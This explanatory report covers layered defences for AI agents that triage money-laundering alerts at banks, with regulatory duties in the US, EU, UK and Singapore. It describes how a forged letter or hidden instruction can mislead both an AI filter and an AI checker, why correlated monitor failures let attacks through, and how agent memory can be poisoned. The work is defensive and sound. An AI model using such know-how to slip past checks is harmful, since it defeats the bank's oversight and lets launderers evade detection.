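False alarms also add up across controls, because any one control can stop an honest case. Four controls that each wrongly stop 2% of cases would together stop 7.8% if they acted independently (1 − 0.98^4). With 20,000 alerts a month, that is about 1,550 extra reviews. Estimates that combine individual rates in this way can be too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined separate measurements of seven safeguards and predicted that the whole set would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but the assembled set refused 83%. The safeguards were protecting old, small language models, but the advice to test the assembled system applies to any bank.

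### Four controls that each miss 30%

Suppose the bank has one main control at each of the four stages, and each misses 30% of attacks. All the rates here are invented. If the controls fail independently, the share of attacks that get past all four is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%

Several layers of defence can fail together if they rely on the same text. Suppose an AI filter screens the customer's letter for contamination, and an AI checker reads the same letter along with the agent's note to catch induced errors. A letter that convincingly claims the bank has already verified the supplier could get past both. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence.

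Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for the chance that two controls miss the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated. With both miss rates at 0.3, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21ρ. Yang found a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of AI judges when referrals to a person counted as misses. At that correlation, the joint miss rate would be 18%, compared with 9% if the misses were unrelated.

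| How the filter and the checker fail | Calculation for all four controls | Attacks that get past all four |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.8% |
| With a correlation of 0.43 | 0.18 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 1.6% |
| Always on the same attacks | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 2.7% |
| Every time, because the attacker has found a letter that defeats both | 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 9% |

The figure in the last row is eleven times that in the first because the attacker has stopped using the attacks that fail. The controls are the same, and each would still miss 30% of the attacks in the original test.

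The alert is less well protected than it appears from these figures, because the control on persistence acts only after the alert is closed. An attack can close the alert by getting past three controls, which happens 2.7% of the time if they fail independently and 30% of the time with the letter.

Shared weaknesses are a problem even for good controls. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), about safety at the underground experiments of the LHC particle accelerator, notes that even a small shared cause can dominate when the separate failure rates are low. If two controls each miss 1% of attacks independently, 0.01% of attacks get past both. If a shared weakness also defeats both controls 0.5% of the time, the total rises to about 0.51%, roughly fifty times as much.

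### Where the next control should go

Suppose the bank can afford only one of three improvements. It could retrain the AI filter to miss 15% of attacks instead of 30%, add a second AI checker that reads the same file, or add ordinary code that compares the supplier's owner with the company register. In this example, the checker and the code would each miss 30% of attacks.

| Next control | Attacks past all controls, if they fail independently | With the letter that defeats both the filter and the checker |
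|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81% | 9% |
| Better AI filter | 0.41% | 9% |
| Second AI checker, also misled by the letter | 0.24% | 9% |
| Register comparison in code | 0.24% | 2.7% |

The second checker and the register comparison look equally good when each is tested alone. Only the register comparison helps against attacks that use the letter, because it doesn't read the letter. It cuts the share of these attacks that close the alert from 30% to 9%.

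Yang's measurements support choosing a second control of a different kind from the first. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of dangerous actions and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, well above the 1.1% expected on the same basis. Using judges from different companies brought no clear advantage. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models improve, so a better second model may not solve the problem either.

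In Yang's test, extra rules reduced the rule set's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The original rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for. A new control has to be good at the relevant task and different from the existing controls, so it is best measured by how many attacks it stops that the others miss. Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, so the 1.3% figure does not predict the result for a bank that faces one.

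Human review may not be an independent check, so it needs the same scrutiny. An analyst who reads the agent's note first may repeat the agent's mistake, and the letter might mislead even an analyst who decides before seeing the note. The bank can use its attack test to measure how often the analyst and the AI checker miss the same case.

Drawing the possible attacks as a tree helps to find points where one control would block several of them. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) did this for a hospital assistant and found that many attacks passed through a few shared points. It then compared sets of controls by how much each set reduced the risk for its cost. At this bank, a forged invoice, a hidden instruction and an honest omission from an otherwise true note all do harm when the case system closes the alert. A comparison with the register at that point could therefore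 stop errors from all three.

The bank has to repeat the attack test after adding the comparison, because the attacker will look for a way around the comparison. If the launderer files a false owner with the register and gives the same name in the letter, the filter, the checker and the comparison all fail, and the share of attacks that get past every control goes back to 9%.

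## What supervisors and laws require

Laws mostly require banks to achieve results, such as reporting suspicions and refusing business with people under sanctions. For example, no law requires a bank to check a supplier's owner against the company register before its AI agent closes an alert. Methods appear mainly in guidance, which carries different weight in different countries.

### What binds a US bank

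The Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations require a bank to run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls and independent testing. The bank must report suspicious activity within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it can't yet identify a suspect. Sanctions law allows civil penalties even when the bank didn't know it was serving a listed person. These duties apply whether a clerk, a fixed rule or an AI agent made the mistake. FinCEN's penalty against U.S. Bank over its alert limits, for instance, didn't depend on any rule about AI.

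Banks must also tell regulators about a serious breach within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). The rule covers computer-security incidents that seriously disrupt a bank, so a single forged letter that closes one alert is unlikely to qualify.

### The April 2026 guidance on models

From 2011, US banks organised their checks on scoring models around joint guidance on model risk, the harm that comes from wrong or misused models. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, which the OCC published as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2.

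The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they did not replace it, so the general guidance now covers these models.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. A footnote preserves the agencies' power to act when poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The old threshold was $1 billion.

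A "model" now means a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, and the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If the importer's bank were American, the guidance would cover the scoring model that raised Monday's alert but not the agent that explained it. It probably wouldn't cover the programs that failed at Starling and Metro Bank either, since Starling's applied a screening configuration and Metro Bank's copied records.

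Even for scoring models, according to Orrick, the new text no longer discusses how to analyse cases in which staff overrule a model, or how to test an adjusted model alongside the original. Banks can still do both, and the evidence on human review and poisoned training data gives them good reasons to.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Nearly eight months later, the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request, though an agency could have published one by other means. It also lists the OCC's April proposal for new anti-money-laundering programme rules, but no final version.

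### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that covers agents. The name follows an executive order and refers to the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", so even a simple chatbot counts. The OCC used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed and approved it.

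The OCC's framework is a guide for its examiners, who inspect banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks don't have to assess themselves against it. Its sixteen components fall under six pillars, and two of the components appear under two pillars each. The right-hand column applies the components to the triage agent.

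| Pillar | Components | What an examiner might ask about the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May staff paste its notes into reports to the authorities? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality | What happens if it recommends closing the wrong alert? |
| Control | Human controls; model risk; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Which tools can it call, and who approves the result? |
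| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting | Who owns it, and who hears about its mistakes? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Can the bank switch it off and still work through its alerts? |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation; vendors; internal audit | Who outside the team has attacked it or rechecked its closures? |

The main principle is that controls can become stricter as the consequences of failure become more serious. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. Likewise, the triage agent would move to a higher tier if the bank let it close alerts by itself.

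This is a sensible way to sort agents, but a bank could misuse it. An agent that only makes recommendations may look low-risk, but analysts often accept wrong ones. The bank should therefore base the tier on how often analysts correct the agent's wrong recommendations, not on whether there is an approval button.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two components that address problems model guidance tends to neglect. Data governance may include the new data an AI system creates through its outputs, logs and feedback, which would include the agent's case notes and memory. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm, such as a few manipulated closures, as well as average performance.

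### What an examiner can do about a weakness

An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank has to address. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets out a rule, made jointly with the FDIC, that limits these criticisms to two grounds. The first is an actual violation of a banking-related law. The second is a practice that is imprudent by generally accepted standards. That practice must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

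Suppose an examiner discovers that the agent can save a lesson about all machinery importers without anyone's approval. No harm is known yet, and a missed launderer usually costs the bank nothing until an authority finds out. The examiner could make an informal "supervisory observation", and the bank could decide not to act on it. If the examiner also finds that the lesson led the bank to miss reports it had to file, the bank may have violated the law, and the examiner could then take the formal route.

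Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now ask about AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts, and that their questions cover its use in customer verification and sanctions screening. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own set of questions, documents and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

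### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty against contamination and output manipulation. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, and their makers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions. Where appropriate, security measures must prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data or pre-trained components, and to inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning after release, its makers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later operations.

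However, most compliance AI isn't high-risk under the Act. The financial uses it lists as high-risk are assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. Banks' money-laundering monitoring and sanctions screening aren't on the list. The credit entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the list also excludes face matching that only confirms a customer's identity.

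The importer's bank could therefore run its scoring model and triage agent without any duty under Article 15. The duty would apply if the bank fed the money-laundering score into a model that decides on personal loans, because the combined system assesses creditworthiness. A team that traces outputs forwards on its map would notice this reuse, which matters legally as well as for security.

The duties for such uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but changes to the Act in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from August 2028.

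The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, is more relevant to alert triage. It allows automated decisions but requires meaningful human intervention when a firm uses one to accept or refuse a customer, or to raise or lower the level of checks on them. This requirement doesn't cover closing an alert, but it does cover lowering the importer's level of checks because of the closed alert. The person who approves the new level therefore needs to see the evidence, not just the word "cleared".

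### Incidents and suppliers under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025 and covers their computer systems whether or not they use AI. A firm must detect, record and classify computer incidents and report the major ones to its supervisor. It must send the initial notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

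Under DORA, an incident is an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. A planted payment reference that makes an assistant leak account details clearly fits this definition. A forged invoice that the importer uploads through the proper page probably doesn't, because nobody has broken into a system. A hidden instruction that makes the agent recommend closure is harder to classify. A bank should decide in advance how to treat one, because the four-hour reporting deadline leaves too little time for a legal debate.

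DORA requires checks, including reconciliations, to keep data accurate when recovering from an incident. This supports counting the cases reviewed again, which would show whether all 600 affected by a false memory were included.

The firm has to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. When a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must include rights of access, inspection and audit, and the firm needs an exit plan. EU authorities also directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system.

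### The UK and Singapore

The UK has no AI law for banks. The FCA applies its existing rules, including the requirement to take reasonable care in organising the business and controlling risk. It fined Monzo, Starling and Metro Bank for breaching that requirement. The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 also require a firm that adopts new technology to assess, before and during adoption, what money-laundering risks the technology may bring, and to reduce them if necessary. A threat model is a good way to show that the bank did this for its triage agent.

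UK rules also make a named senior manager responsible for money-laundering compliance. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has had model risk principles in force since May 2024. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models, and unlike the American guidance, they don't exclude generative AI. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of advances in AI.

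In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines written specifically for AI. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents. A firm would list its AI uses, rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and match its controls to the rating. The proposal allowed firms twelve months to comply after final publication, so guidelines issued in 2026 would take full effect in 2027.

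Breaking MAS guidelines isn't an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk, so they have more force than the US model guidance. Singapore also has binding notices, one of which requires a bank to tell MAS within an hour of discovering a serious technology incident.

### When a vendor supplies the model

In all these places, a bank that buys an AI system keeps its own legal duties. DORA makes the financial firm fully responsible at all times for complying with the law, and UK outsourcing rules do the same for important functions. A bank can sue its vendor for breach of contract, but the bank is still responsible for a missing suspicious activity report.

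The AI Act directly requires the vendor that develops a high-risk system to meet Article 15. The bank using the system must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. A bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the developer's duties. A bank that wants to fine-tune a bought credit model should therefore get legal advice first.

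In September 2026 the US banking agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do in regulated banking activities, but the new guidance would be less prescriptive and, like the current guidance, non-binding. A bank could decide that other factors make up for a young company's refusal to share information or allow visits. Examiners would give weight to the bank's "reasonable judgment". The agencies extended the comment period in November, so the 2023 guidance still applies.

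That flexibility helps small vendors, but it can leave a bank responsible for a model whose training labels it has never seen. The April model guidance doesn't solve this either. It acknowledges that a bank may be unable to validate a vendor's model but says the principles still apply. The bank therefore needs its own test set and a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before changing the model or its hidden instructions.

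### Keeping records and correcting reports

US banks must keep each suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years, and records of transactions covered by sanctions rules for ten years. EU and UK banks generally keep records of customer checks and transactions for five years after the relationship ends. These rules were not written with AI agents in mind, and it is unclear whether the supporting documents include the exact text a model read, which the bank needs to rerun a suspect case.

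The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, though other laws may require longer. The invented bank took about six months to find the link between the importer's sender and its supplier, so a bank that deleted its logs after the minimum period would have lost them just as the investigation started.

The worst gap concerns alerts that a bank closes. In October 2025, FinCEN and the US banking agencies confirmed that a bank doesn't have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. This saves a lot of paperwork on harmless alerts, but it also means that a bank that wrongly clears an alert may lack the log it needs to trace the error. A short automatic log of the documents, model version and reason for each decision would take analysts almost no time.

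FinCEN's filing instructions call for a corrected report when a bank finds an error in one it filed, and an amended report when it learns something new that doesn't justify a follow-up report on continuing activity. If the bank never filed, it has to file late. The 30 days to file run from the date the bank detected the facts, which is hard to determine when the bank uses agents. In the importer's case, the agent retrieved the register entry linking the two companies on the first day, but no person noticed it for six months. A bank would argue that retrieving a document with software isn't detection, but a regulator might reply that the bank used the software for detection.

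EU data protection law adds a duty to correct inaccurate personal data and to tell everyone who received the data about the correction, unless telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The duty applies to data about the importer's owner but not to data about the company, and secrecy rules limit what the owner can learn about any report.

### The duties at each stage

| Stage | Duty | Evidence an examiner could ask for | Gap |
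|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | AI Act: guard high-risk systems against poisoning, from December 2027. DORA: protect the integrity of data, now | Provenance records, comparisons of lists with the official source, logs of rejected files | Most money-laundering tools aren't high-risk, and a forged upload isn't a break-in |
| Out-of-scope data | UK: assess new technology before adopting it. OCC framework: define permitted uses (guidance only) | Tested languages, countries and products; counts of abstentions and rejected records | No rule sets a threshold at which a system must abstain |
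| Induced error | Binding everywhere: report suspicions and comply with sanctions | Attack tests, rechecked closures, the share of planted errors that analysts caught | The law sets no acceptable error rate and mostly applies after the harm |
| Persistence | AI Act: control feedback loops in high-risk systems, from December 2027. EU data law: correct personal data, now | A log of what each decision read and wrote; proof that a correction reached every copy | The feedback duty may not reach an agent that only writes notes, and US banks needn't record why they didn't file |

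The evidence column lists more than most of the duties require. If an examiner asks what share of planted errors analysts caught, the bank may answer that nobody has measured it, and unless there is a formal finding, the bank could do nothing further.

### Is non-binding guidance enough?

*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance did not set rules. The argument has considerable merit. The general duties were enough to support large fines against three UK banks, and the failures in those cases came from ordinary software that an AI law might not have covered. Technical rules also become outdated. A regulation written in 2024 to address hostile commands in a chat window would not have covered agents that poison their own memory.

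The OCC likewise says its framework will change as the technology does. It also wants examiners to exercise judgement, which is reasonable because a small bank that uses a language model to tidy its emails doesn't need the same controls as a bank whose AI agents close alerts.

State attorneys general have asked Congress for firmer rules, while federal agencies spent the year leaving AI agents outside their guidance, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop the new limits on examiners because the limits could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities in January 2026 for waiting to see what happens, and asked the FCA for practical guidance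 by the end of the year.

Bankers may also find this freedom uncomfortable. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the April text for leaving banks to resolve many concerns about agents on their own. The OCC had named data poisoning among the governance challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), but it did not issue its framework for agents until November.

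The case for relying on general duties is weakest where failures stay hidden, because those duties work through punishment and nobody can punish a failure that hasn't been discovered. Starling's screening fault lasted more than five years, and a manipulated agent could go unnoticed for as long.

A binding duty to look for errors would deal with this better than a binding list of controls. For example, a rule could require banks to have independent investigators recheck a random sample of AI-assisted closures each year, plant known errors among them and report the results to the supervisor. The rule wouldn't mention prompt injection or any particular model, so it would go out of date slowly. It would cost money, and small banks might need to share the work. The independent testing that US law already requires could perhaps include these checks, if examiners asked for them and were free to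 object when a bank refused.
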